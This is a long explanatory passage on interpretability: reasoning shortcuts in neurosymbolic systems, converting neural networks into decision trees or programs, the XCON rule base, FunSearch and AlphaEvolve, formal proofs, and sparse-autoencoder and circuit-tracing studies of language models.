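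Other methods need only a few labelled examples. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* uses one per concept, which is enough to choose between mappings that fit the labels equally well. Marconato and colleagues report a proof from 2025 that such examples can reduce the number of shortcuts as much as full concept labels do. The proof assumes that the network's internal representations of different concepts form separate clusters, which is reasonable for handwritten digits but harder to guarantee for street scenes.

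Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, tied each output of the network to exactly one logical statement, where earlier methods passed a spread of probabilities to the rules. This significantly reduced shortcuts, but they too used variants of the handwritten digits. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) adds background knowledge about how concepts are related, so that training favours some combinations over others. This can separate two concepts only if the background knowledge treats them differently.

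Engineers can also look for the problem before they train anything. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as "pedestrian or red light" meaning the same as "red light or pedestrian". It treats the search for mappings as a logic puzzle and checks whether there is more than one solution. If the intended mapping is the only one, a system that gets all the labels right must also have the right concepts. A unique solution is the nearest thing to a guarantee that the names are accurate, and engineers can establish it from the rules and training cases together, without inspecting the network.

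An apparently easier approach is to let the network learn its own concepts and name them afterwards by comparing its outputs with some labelled pictures. This is Wentworth's test of deleting the labels and then working them out again. It succeeds if the network has only shuffled the concepts, for example by consistently outputting 8 for a 4 and 4 for an 8, but fails if the network outputs 6 for two different digits, because no single name is correct for that output.

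### Admitting that a name is doubtful

Where a shortcut can't be removed, a system could at least indicate that its concepts are uncertain. Neurosymbolic systems tend to be very confident about their concepts even when they are wrong. One reason is that most treat the concepts as independent of one another once the picture is known. In the two-bit task, reading every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gives the right labels. Shown a 1 followed by a 0, a system that reflected this ambiguity would give a probability of 50% to "1, 0" and 50% to "0, 1". A system that has to give each bit a separate probability can get no closer than 50% for each, which implies a 25% chance of "1, 1". That reading would give the wrong label, so training penalises these probabilities and the system becomes confident in one reading.

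A 2024 method called *bears* gets around this by training several networks in a way that favors different shortcuts. In the driving example, one network might label pedestrians as red lights and another might label red lights as pedestrians, but all of them would label green lights the same way. Averaging their outputs gives low confidence for pedestrians and red lights and high confidence for green lights. Five to ten networks are usually enough, and people can then label the low-confidence concepts first. A more recent method, NeSyDM, achieves a similar effect with a single diffusion model that fills in the concepts step by step, so that each can depend on the others.

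All of these systems start with correct rules. If a system also has to learn its rules, it can get the labels right with the wrong concepts, the wrong rules or both, which researchers call a *joint reasoning shortcut*. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a model that has to decide whether the sum of two digits is odd. Its training data contains only pairs in which both digits are even, both are odd, or the first is odd and the second even. The model could represent each odd digit as 1 and each even digit as 0, and learn to subtract the second number from the first. This gives the right answers for the training pairs (0, 0 and 1), but it gives −1 instead of 1 for an even digit followed by an odd one.

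Here both the concepts and the rule are wrong. The concepts should be the digits, but the model no longer distinguishes a 3 from a 5, and its rule subtracts where it should add. Labelling the digits could correct the concepts without necessarily correcting the rule, though anyone who read the rule could see that it subtracts.

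## Do very large rule sets, programs and proofs still explain anything?

A symbolic model may have too many parts for anyone to follow, even if every name in it is accurate. Minsky made this point in the 1990 essay where he called neural networks opaque. He wrote that symbolic systems sometimes solve problems by manipulating large expressions whose separate terms mean very little. This can happen when a program converts a logical formula into a *canonical form*, a standard layout that makes all formulas look alike.

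His example uses four statements, A, B, C and D, each of which is true or false. Letters side by side mean "and", and ∨ means "or":

```
A ∨ B ∨ C ∨ D
AB ∨ AC ∨ AD ∨ BC ∨ BD ∨ CD
ABC ∨ ABD ∨ ACD ∨ BCD
```

No term appears in more than one of these formulas, so a program that compares them term by term will find nothing in common. Yet the first means that at least one of the four statements is true, the second at least two, and the third at least three. Minsky rewrote them as S(1), S(2) and S(3), which makes the relationship obvious.

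A patient reader can find the pattern among six terms. But the rule that any 10 of 20 conditions are enough takes 184,756 terms in this layout, each with ten letters. Small changes also become hard to see. If someone deletes CD, the second formula above means "at least two, unless the only two are C and D". Hardly anyone would notice a missing term in the longer formula.

Minsky thought that a canonical form simplifies some computations but loses *intermediate-level concepts*, the ideas between the smallest parts and the whole. Examples are "at least two of these" and Metagol's invented predicate for "parent". These concepts can disappear when knowledge is spread over too many weights in a network or split into pieces that are too small in a formula. The loss may not matter for easy problems, but Minsky expected it to matter for hard ones, because people usually make sense of a complicated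 situation by finding an analogy or a variation on something familiar.

### Turning a network into a tree

An extreme case is a neural network rewritten as a decision tree. Many networks consist of *rectified linear units*, or ReLUs. Each computes a weighted sum and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so for any input each unit is either on or off. Once we know which units are on, the network reduces to one weighted sum of the inputs. A tree can therefore test the units one after another and give the corresponding sum at the end of each path.

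Here is an invented fragment of a network for judging loans, where i is the applicant's income and d is their debt, both in tens of thousands of dollars:

```
unit 1 = i − d                      (or 0 if negative)
unit 2 = d − 2                      (or 0 if negative)
unit 3 = unit 1 − 3 × unit 2 + 1    (or 0 if negative)
```

The equivalent tree tests the three units in order:

```
Is i − d > 0?
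   yes: Is d − 2 > 0?
           yes: Is i − 4d + 7 > 0?
           no:  Is i − d + 1 > 0?
   no:  Is d − 2 > 0?
           yes: Is 7 − 3d > 0?
           no:  Is 1 > 0?
```

All four questions in the last column are about unit 3, but each has a different form depending on which earlier units are on. The questions are exact, but no lender would recognise "income minus four times the debt, plus seven" as a reason, because the 4 and the 7 result only from multiplying out the weights.

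When a neural network is converted into a decision tree, each extra hidden unit can double the number of paths through the tree. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) give the example of a network with hidden layers of two and three units, which has up to 2⁵ = 32 paths. Most of their experiments used layers of eight and four units, which allow up to 4,096 paths. One dataset, on types of forest, needed layers of 64 and 32 units. That network is still tiny by modern standards, but it allows up to 2⁹⁶ paths, or about 8 × 10²⁸.

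Many of these paths are impossible, because no input switches the units on and off in the combination they require. In the loan example, the answer to "Is i − d + 1 > 0?" is always yes, since that question comes up only when i is greater than d. Monke and colleagues' program saves space by building only the paths that the available data follow. They estimate that a network with 10,000 hidden units would still take between 31 and 630 gigabytes of memory. A new input may need a path that the program did not build, which it can add only by going back to the original network.

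Researchers disagree about what rewriting a neural network as a decision tree achieves. In *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, Aytekin (2022) first claimed that the equivalence made networks "interpretable by design" and the idea of a black box obsolete. In an abstract revised two weeks later, Aytekin claimed only that the work "paves the way to tackle their black-box nature". *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves the equivalence for every feedforward ReLU network and treats each test in the tree as a statement in propositional logic, so that the network becomes a symbolic reasoner. In *Deriving equivalent symbol-based decision models from feedforward neural networks*, Seidel and Borghoff (2025) argue that such trees make a network's inner workings transparent.

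Monke and colleagues found the trees they had built too complex to understand. They made the symbolic version understandable by turning part of it back into numbers, reporting how much each feature added to the weighted sum at the end of each path.

The rewriting does help when a network has learned something simple. Monke and colleagues trained one to compute the absolute value of a number, which means dropping any minus sign. The weights they recovered were −1 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, which matches the textbook definition. They also found that some networks had learned only a single linear formula, so a much simpler model would have been enough. But the tree explains these networks because what they learned is simple. When a network has learned something complicated, the tree is just as complicated and much longer.

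### 6,200 rules for assembling computers

Hand-written programs can also become too large for their authors to understand. The best-known case among expert systems is XCON, originally called R1, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (not the Drew McDermott who ridiculed names like UNDERSTAND) built for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). A typical order for one of DEC's VAX computers contained about 90 components, including cabinets, devices and cables. XCON checked each order for missing components and drew diagrams of how the parts fitted together. McDermott (1980) reports in *R1* that XCON needed more than 3,300 pieces of information about some 420 components.

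Unlike MYCIN, which worked backwards from a question, XCON worked forwards. At each step it looked for a rule that matched the partly assembled computer and carried out that rule's action. A simplified rule might be: "If a module is in a cabinet, there is space for its power supply, and the order does not include that power supply, then add it."

DEC had already tried and failed to write a conventional program for the job. According to *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a set of university teaching notes, XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, with 95% to 98% accuracy, and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year.

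*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 60 a week. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change.

Some of this work was unavoidable, because DEC kept changing its products. A neural network trained on old orders would have needed updating too. But *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (Yen, Juang and MacGregor, 1991), which calls the maintenance a "nightmare", also blames the way people write large rule bases. The rules usually don't specify each one's role in the whole system, which makes them hard to understand and modify.

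Minsky described how this happens. Rule-based systems attracted programmers because they seemed modular. Whenever a system made a mistake, someone could add another rule. This works well at first, but each new rule is more likely than the last to interact with the others in unexpected ways. Suppose a programmer gives XCON a rule that puts a new disk drive in the first free space in a cabinet. The rule is correct by itself, but if the drive takes the space meant for a power supply, the rule for placing the power supply no longer applies. Neither rule mentions the other, so a programmer who reads them one at a time could easily miss the conflict.

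The trace remains fairly useful as the rule set grows. If a finished design has no power supply, an engineer can list the rules that the program applied and find the one that filled the space. Predicting how a change to the rules will affect future orders is much harder, because the effect depends on every rule that might interact with the change. Engineers may therefore be able to explain one output of a system with thousands of readable rules even though nobody understands the whole system.

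DEC responded by developing a new rule language, RIME, and rewriting XCON in it. Yen and colleagues proposed a similar remedy, separating a rule's purpose from how the program carries it out. In their example, one rule displays a car's status whenever the driver's door is open. Separate procedures check the tyre pressure and the brake fluid, and the operation "display status" is explicitly defined to run every check that applies. A reader can understand the rule without reading the checks, and a programmer can add a battery check without changing the rule. NEOMYCIN had made its strategy readable in much the same way, by recording its purpose separately from the medical facts.

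### How many parts are too many?

Wentworth's post about labels also started an argument about size. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that a symbolic model might need far fewer unlabelled parts. If a probabilistic model needs 5 parts for a task and a neural network needs 5,000, the probabilistic model is obviously easier to understand. But if the probabilistic model needs a trillion parts and the neural network a quadrillion, nobody can read either, even though the probabilistic model is still a thousand times smaller.

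Another reader doubted that the saving would usually be large, arguing that flexible probabilistic models need about as many parameters as neural networks. The reader made exceptions for processes that people already understand well, as in many physics experiments, and for data so noisy that a simple model captures everything there is to learn.

Byrnes was thinking of a system with general intelligence, which would need a model of the whole world. That model would have to include the fact that tyres are usually black, the etiquette of wearing white after Labor Day, and a sense of when a certain inequality might help with a mathematics problem. He accepted that Lake and colleagues' program for drawing handwritten characters is readable. But he thought a model of everything might be a billion times more complicated, and he couldn't see how anyone would attach English names to the intuitions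 that Martin Luther King Jr. used when writing a speech.

Tan Zhi-Xuan, a researcher in probabilistic programming, answered by pointing to large symbolic models that people already use. The Unity game engine models the physical world, Pixar's RenderMan models how light forms an image, and GLEAMviz models how epidemics spread between populations. Each may be too complex for one person to understand completely, but people designed them and keep extending them as their understanding improves. Tan considered them far more interpretable than neural networks trained to do similar things.

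These examples show that a large number of parts doesn't by itself make a model unreadable. Someone who wants to know why a glass looks wrong in a Pixar film can study the code for refraction and ignore the code for hair. XCON had far fewer parts than a modern game engine, but its parts were less clearly separated. But the examples are weaker evidence about general intelligence. Physicists understood optics long before anyone wrote RenderMan, so the programmers had a theory to divide into modules, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of what makes a good speech.

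Good labels would not be enough either. One reader imagined converting a neural network into a diagram with a billion nodes and concluded that it would still overwhelm people, even if each node had an accurate description a few paragraphs long. Reading one description a minute, day and night, would take about 1,900 years.

In 2022, Tan conceded that programs for writing such models automatically were still at an early stage. Language models have since become good at programming, so we can now examine symbolic objects that machines produce themselves.

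### Short programs that people have learned from

FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to write many versions of a short function. A separate program runs each version and scores the result, and the language model uses the best versions to write new ones. People write the rest of the program, so the search changes only its most important part.

In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) used FunSearch on the *cap set problem*. The task is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions in each dimension, with no three on a line. In eight dimensions, the largest known set had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512.

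FunSearch outputs a program that builds the set, and people can study the program in ways they can't study a bare list of 512 points. When the researchers read a program for a closely related problem in 12 dimensions, they noticed that it treated the dimensions as four groups of three. Rotating the order within any group didn't change the result. Nobody had told the system to look for this symmetry. The researchers then searched only for solutions that had it, which made larger problems manageable and led to better results. Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician on the project, said that he learns something when he studies FunSearch's solutions.

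AlphaEvolve, a later DeepMind system, can change much longer programs, but some of its results are just as compact. One is a formula that helps Google decide which machine should run a computing job, described by Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) in *AlphaEvolve*. If c is the share of a machine's free processing power that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory, the formula gives the machine a cost of

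c + m + m/c + c/m

and favours the machine with the lowest cost. For example, a machine on which the job would take 10% of both has a cost of 0.1 + 0.1 + 1 + 1 = 2.2. If the job would take 10% of another machine's processing power but 40% of its memory, the cost is 0.1 + 0.4 + 4 + 0.25 = 4.75.

A reader can work out why the formula makes sense. The last two terms are smallest when c and m are equal, so the formula favors machines on which the job would use up both resources at the same rate. This makes a machine less likely to run out of memory while much of its processing power is idle. The formula recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Google chose it over a neural network partly because engineers can interpret it, debug it and predict what it will do.

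Another AlphaEvolve result is harder to learn from. Since 1969, the best general method known for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices had taken 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers. The method is a list of 48 products, each multiplying one weighted sum of entries by another. Anyone can confirm that it works by expanding the products and collecting terms. But it is hard to tell from the list why 48 products are enough, or whether 47 might be.

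### Proofs that a computer has checked

A mathematical proof can have the same problem. Lean is a language for writing proofs in enough detail for a computer to check every step. MYCIN could show which rules it had used but couldn't justify them, whereas a Lean proof justifies its conclusion all the way down to definitions and axioms. If the checker accepts the proof, the statement is true, but the proof may still not show a reader why it is true.

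The product of three consecutive whole numbers, such as 4 × 5 × 6 = 120, is always divisible by 6. One proof checks all six possible remainders when the first number is divided by 6. Another uses the fact that any three consecutive numbers include an even number and a multiple of 3. A computer can verify both proofs, but the second also shows why the theorem is true. The same idea shows immediately that the product of five consecutive numbers is divisible by 5.

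Machines now write proofs as well as check them, which makes automatic checking more valuable. Lean, for example, rejects any step that depends on a wrong plus or minus sign, while in an ordinary manuscript a reader has to find the mistake.

Mathematicians have argued about the value of unreadable proofs since at least 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their proof relied on a computer to check more than a thousand cases, and many mathematicians were unhappy with it. William Thurston (1994), in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, thought their unhappiness had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was correct and instead reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof". In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a version that a computer could check from beginning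 to end. This removed any remaining doubt about the theorem, but it didn't give mathematicians the understanding that Thurston thought they wanted.

Writing a formal proof can, however, help people understand an argument. In 2020, Peter Scholze asked for help checking a theorem that he had proved with Dustin Clausen. The proof was so intricate that he had trouble keeping all its parts in his head. A team led by Johan Commelin translated it into Lean, which meant asking Scholze about many of the details. In *Half a year of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2021), Scholze credited the work with showing him that his proof succeeded because it turned a difficult problem about real numbers into an easier one about whole numbers. But he learned this while people were taking the argument apart and rebuilding it. When a machine writes the Lean code by itself, no one does this unless they choose to study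 the proof afterwards.

For software, a guarantee is often more useful than insight. It took about 20 person-years to produce a machine-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. Users of seL4 have little reason to read the proof, since a computer has already checked it.

They do need to read the statement that the proof establishes. Suppose a proof shows that programs built from a software library cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size, provided they run as a single thread (one sequence of instructions at a time). The proof doesn't cover larger inputs or programs with several threads, and it doesn't show that the library computes the right answers. A user who sees only the word "verified" could easily assume otherwise.

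## Can a readable description be extracted from a neural network?

An exact translation of a neural network into a decision tree is usually too long to read. Researchers have therefore looked for shorter descriptions that capture most of what a trained network does. If they can find accurate ones, an engineer could train a network and then extract a readable model from it. The advantage of symbolic systems would then lie in the form of the finished model, regardless of how it was built.

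### Fitting a tree to a network's answers

The simplest approach uses only the network's inputs and outputs. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) introduced TREPAN, which queries a network and fits a decision tree to its outputs.

An ordinary tree learner runs short of data towards the bottom of the tree because every test divides the examples into smaller groups, but TREPAN can generate more. For the branch covering patients over 60 with chest pain, for example, it generates patients who meet both conditions, picks their other features at random according to how common each value is in the training data, and uses the network to diagnose them. It uses at least 1,000 cases, real and generated, to choose each test.

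To decide which branch to extend next, TREPAN scores each one:

(share of all cases that reach the branch) × (share of those on which the tree and the network disagree)

A branch that 20% of cases reach, with 10% disagreement, scores 0.02. A branch that 5% of cases reach, with 50% disagreement, scores 0.025, so TREPAN extends it first. TREPAN's tests can also take the form "at least 2 of these 3 conditions". One such test could express the rule that any 10 of 20 conditions are enough, whereas an ordinary tree would have to be enormous to express it.

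Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 tests and tried the method on four datasets:

| | Accuracy of network | Accuracy of TREPAN's tree | Accuracy of a tree learned from the data | TREPAN's agreement with network | Tests in TREPAN's tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Heart disease** | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| **Gene promoters in DNA** | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
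| **Protein-coding DNA** | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| **Votes in Congress** | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

The extracted trees were more accurate than trees learned directly from the data, and small enough to print on a page. But nobody checked whether people understood them, and Craven and Shavlik instead counted the tests and symbols in each tree.

Even at the highest agreement in the table, 95.9% on the voting data, the tree and the network gave different answers for about 18 of the 435 members of Congress whose party they were predicting. With only two parties, one of the answers must be right each time, so the accuracy figures imply that the network was right about 12 of the 18 and the tree about 6. For all 18, the path through the tree explains an answer that the network did not give. These 18 include every member whom the network got right and the tree got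 wrong, so the tree does not explain what made the network more accurate.

Agreement doesn't prove that the two models reach their predictions in the same way, as Rudin's example of using race to imitate arrest predictions shows. TREPAN fills in each feature independently, as LIME can, so some of its queries to the network combine features that a real patient would be very unlikely to have.

### A tree that replaces the network

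In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) extracted decision trees from networks that control something, such as the paddle in the video game Pong. They wanted trees mainly because it is much easier to prove things about a tree than about a network.

Imitation is harder in a game, since one wrong move can lead to a position that the network would never have reached. Their method, VIPER, therefore lets the tree play, asks the network what it would have done in each position, adds the answers to the training data and fits a new tree. It also gives more weight to positions where a mistake is expensive:

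weight = expected score if the network chooses the move − expected score after the worst move

When the ball is far away, all moves are about equally good and the weight is close to zero.

A tree with three nodes (a single test with two outcomes) balanced a pole on a moving cart. A simplified version of Pong took 31 nodes and the Atari version 769. All three trees matched the networks' perfect scores. For a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and scored slightly less than the network (4,014 against 4,189). The Atari network played from the picture on the screen, but its tree used seven numerical features that people had chosen before the extraction began, including the position and speed of the ball.

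Bastani and colleagues then tried to prove that the tree for simplified Pong could never lose, but their checking program found that it could. If the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The original network did not fail in that position, although they couldn't rule out that it failed in others. Anyone who had used the tree to explain the network would have wrongly concluded that the network had this fault, and a proof that the tree could never lose would not have applied to the network.

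The researchers repaired the tree by adding one test at the top and proved that the new tree never loses the simplified game. If the tree plays instead of the network, it no longer matters how closely the two agree, because the path through the tree is the computation that produces each move. This works only for tasks that a tree can do well enough.

Stan and colleagues classed 79 of the 273 studies in their review as extracting symbolic knowledge from trained networks. That line of work has levelled off since 2020, while work on hybrid systems has grown.

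### Splitting activations into features

Large language models can't be described by a short decision tree, so researchers study their internal workings. As a model reads text, each layer produces a list of numbers called *activations*. Models seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept a pattern of activations that overlaps with others, which researchers call *superposition*. As a result, a single number need not stand for one concept.

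An invented example needs only two numbers and three concepts:

```
French text     (1, 0)
legal text      (0, 1)
computer code   (−1, −1)
```

The activations (2, 0) could mean French at strength 2. They could also mean French at strength 3 with legal text and code at strength 1 each, since (3, 0) + (0, 1) + (−1, −1) is also (2, 0). The first reading is more believable because it involves fewer concepts.

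A *sparse autoencoder* makes the same assumption. It is a small network that converts activations into a much longer list of *features*, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. A typical training procedure minimises

(squared difference between the real and rebuilt activations) + α × (penalty for active features)

where a larger α leaves fewer features active.

Researchers train the autoencoder without specifying what its features should mean. They then collect passages that activate a feature, and usually have a language model write a label for it. They can test the label by having a language model use it to predict which other passages will activate the feature.

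A label can fit the passages that activate a feature and still be wrong. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe a feature that responds when a model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. From the passages alone, they thought it represented sums ending in 5. Every such sum ends in 5, so the examples fitted both labels, but the correct label describes a rule's condition rather than its conclusion. They caught the mistake because they could check every pair of numbers, but nobody can check every possible input for a feature that concerns harmful requests.

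### Would another run find the same features?

If an autoencoder found the model's real concepts, a second one trained on the same activations should find them too. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by changing only the random starting values for training. In an autoencoder with 131,000 features for one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features also appeared in other runs. They recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

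Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked more closely at which features come back. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but this average hides a split. Many features reappeared almost every time, and a smaller group almost never did. (The two studies used different models and sizes of autoencoder, so the higher figure isn't a sign of progress.)

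Removing the stable features harmed the rebuilt activations and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features tended to concern spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic explanations, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

As a group, the unstable features covered much the same region of the activations in every run, so they weren't random noise, but each run divided the region differently. An explanation that mentions one of these features therefore depends partly on chance in training, like the lender's explanation that counted debt for or against the same applicant.

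Gerasimov and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues, in which autoencoders produced features with plausible labels even for language models with random weights. Some saliency maps failed a similar test. A plausible label is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects anything the model has learned.

### How Dallas leads to Austin

Features explain little until someone works out how they produce an answer. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic do this by building *attribution graphs*.

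They first train a relative of the sparse autoencoder to replace the model's *multi-layer perceptrons*, which process information at each position in the text. The result is the *replacement model*. For a given prompt, they then add *error nodes* to make up any difference between its activations and the original model's. They also hold fixed the model's *attention*, which moves information between positions.

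After that, the effects of features on one another are simple sums. The strength of an arrow from one feature to another is

(activity of the first feature) × (weight connecting the two)

and the total input to a feature is the sum of the arrows that lead to it. A graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so a program removes the unimportant ones. It typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. People then group related features by hand.

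*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a small commercial model, using 30 million features. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin".

Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested it on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step, though the graph also contained direct arrows from Dallas to Austin, so this was not the only route.

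Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published come from that quarter, and they stress that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

### What the graphs leave out

The replacement model is a rough copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested one built for a smaller model, leaving out the easiest predictions. Without corrections, it predicted the same next word or word fragment as the original in only 50% of cases. The error nodes close this gap for a given prompt, but no one can interpret them. In one test, a user disguised a request for password-stealing software with odd spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes for the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show how the model had recognised and refused the request.

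Holding attention fixed also leaves out part of the explanation. When asked to choose the year in which World War II ended, Claude picked option B, 1945. The graph traced this choice to a feature that marks B as the correct option, but it did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step depended on attention.

Features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and looked for a feature active in all of them. They found none, because the network used to extract features, a relative of the autoencoder, had split the concept into many specialised versions. A person can group these versions by hand, but the result depends on that person's judgement. *ADAG* (2026) automates part of the job by having a language model summarise what activates each group of nodes and what the group contributes to the output. This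 saves labour, but the summaries can be wrong in the same way as automatic labels.

The last doubt is whether the graph is faithful to the real mechanism. If it is, changing a feature should have the same effects in both models. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew with each further layer.

### Training a network to be readable

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed the training instead. They trained language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero, which left about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest *circuit*, or part of the model, that could perform it with everything else held at its average value. These circuits were about a sixteenth the size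 of those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

One task is to close a piece of quoted text in Python with the same mark that opened it, either single or double. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, the model's attention uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies its type from the second.

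Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and treats a high average as a sign of a list within a list. With invented numbers, two open brackets among 20 symbols give an average of 0.1, but two among 80 give 0.025, which is lower than the 0.05 from a single bracket among 20. A long nested list should therefore make the model produce one closing bracket instead of two. Gao and colleagues understood the mechanism well enough to predict this mistake, and their test confirmed it. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

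The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day examining each by hand. The main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them. The description therefore covers what those parts do in this task and may not cover what they do elsewhere.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a single weight has one description that holds for all kinds of text. They set the weight to zero, found where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short Python functions to pick out those places. One weight mattered around words for speaking, such as "called" and "shouted".

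To test a function, they measure how much of the damage disappears when they restore the weight only in the places it picks out. They then restore the weight only in all the other places. A function passes if the first recovers at least 75% of the loss and the second no more than 25%. It also can't apply to more than half of the text, or "everywhere" would pass. The table gives the share of nonzero weights that had a passing description:

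| | On the text used to write it | Reliably, on new text |
|---|---|---|
| **Sparse model, Python code** | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| **Sparse model, simple stories** | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| **Ordinary model, simple stories** | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| **Ordinary model, general text** | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but most weights in the sparse models still have no reliable description. Even a description that passes shows only when the weight matters, not what it does in those cases. The drop from the first column to the second is a reason for caution about automatic labels in general. In the ordinary models, 9.0% and 5.0% of weights had descriptions that also passed on a single new piece of text, but very few passed reliably across ten.

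### From a trained network to a program

A few researchers have gone further and turned trained networks into code. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, worked with *recurrent* networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a memory of what they have read. Their system, MIPS, first looks for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly. It then checks whether the memory takes only a few distinct values. In a network that adds binary numbers, the memory always fell into one of four tight clusters, which is what two yes-or-no digits would produce. MIPS replaces the clusters with digits, writes out a table of how they change, and searches for the shortest formulas that fit the table. For addition, it found

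```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b + c + d > 1
```

where c and d are the next digits of the two numbers, and `^` gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. If c and d are both 1 and b is 0, the program writes 0 and sets b to 1. Anyone who has learned addition at school can recognise b as the digit to carry, although the program gives it no name. Michaud and colleagues went on to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, including ones they had never tested.

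MIPS found working programs for 32 of 62 tasks. A network had already learned each of the 62 tasks perfectly, so the other 30 were failures of extraction. Some networks had noisy memories. Others, such as those trained to find the most common digit, stored information as continuous values that did not form clusters.

A correct program can also be unreadable. When the task is to sum the last five numbers, MIPS normally produces code that passes each number along and adds up the five. Without its simplification steps, it produces a program that starts with values such as 198, −11 and 483 and contains lines like `next_a = -b+c+190`. Both programs compute the same sum, but hardly anyone could tell that from reading the second.

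Max Tegmark, a member of the team, had made a safety argument for this kind of work with Steve Omohundro in 2023. They argued that the only way to guarantee control of very capable AI is to prove that it meets requirements set by people. Proofs about large networks are extremely difficult, but other software could turn what a network had learned about a task into a program and prove that program safe. People would then have to trust only the proof checker and the stated requirements, not the network. As the Pong example shows, they would also have to run the program instead of the network, so the program would need to be about as capable as the network.

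In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to small transformers, the kind of network behind language models. RASP is a programming language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. A program can select earlier positions, average the values there, and transform the result. To find the most common letter in "abaab", for example, it can average over all the positions, get 0.6 for a and 0.4 for b, and output the letter with the higher average.

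A transformer can be translated exactly into a program if one of its components is exactly linear, and closely if that component is nearly linear. But the program's length grows exponentially with the number of layers, so Huang and colleagues remove every part that makes little difference and replace learned tables of numbers with simple operations such as "is the same letter". They accept a program if it gives the same answers as the network on at least 90% of inputs.

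The method often found short programs for networks that could handle longer inputs than those they were trained on, but it failed for networks that couldn't. This suggests that those networks had never learned a simple procedure, in which case no method could have extracted one.

### Does forcing readability cost too much?

Gao and colleagues say that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability. They haven't managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they doubt such models will ever match the best ordinary ones.

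Some critics expect any similar method to have this problem. Neural networks work well, they argue, because training can find whatever concepts suit the data. Weak pressure towards a readable form leaves a network almost as hard to read as before, while strong pressure stops it from learning the concepts it needs. On this view, a large drop in performance suggests that the imposed form doesn't match the structure of the problem. A form that did match might even make training easier, but someone would have to discover it first.

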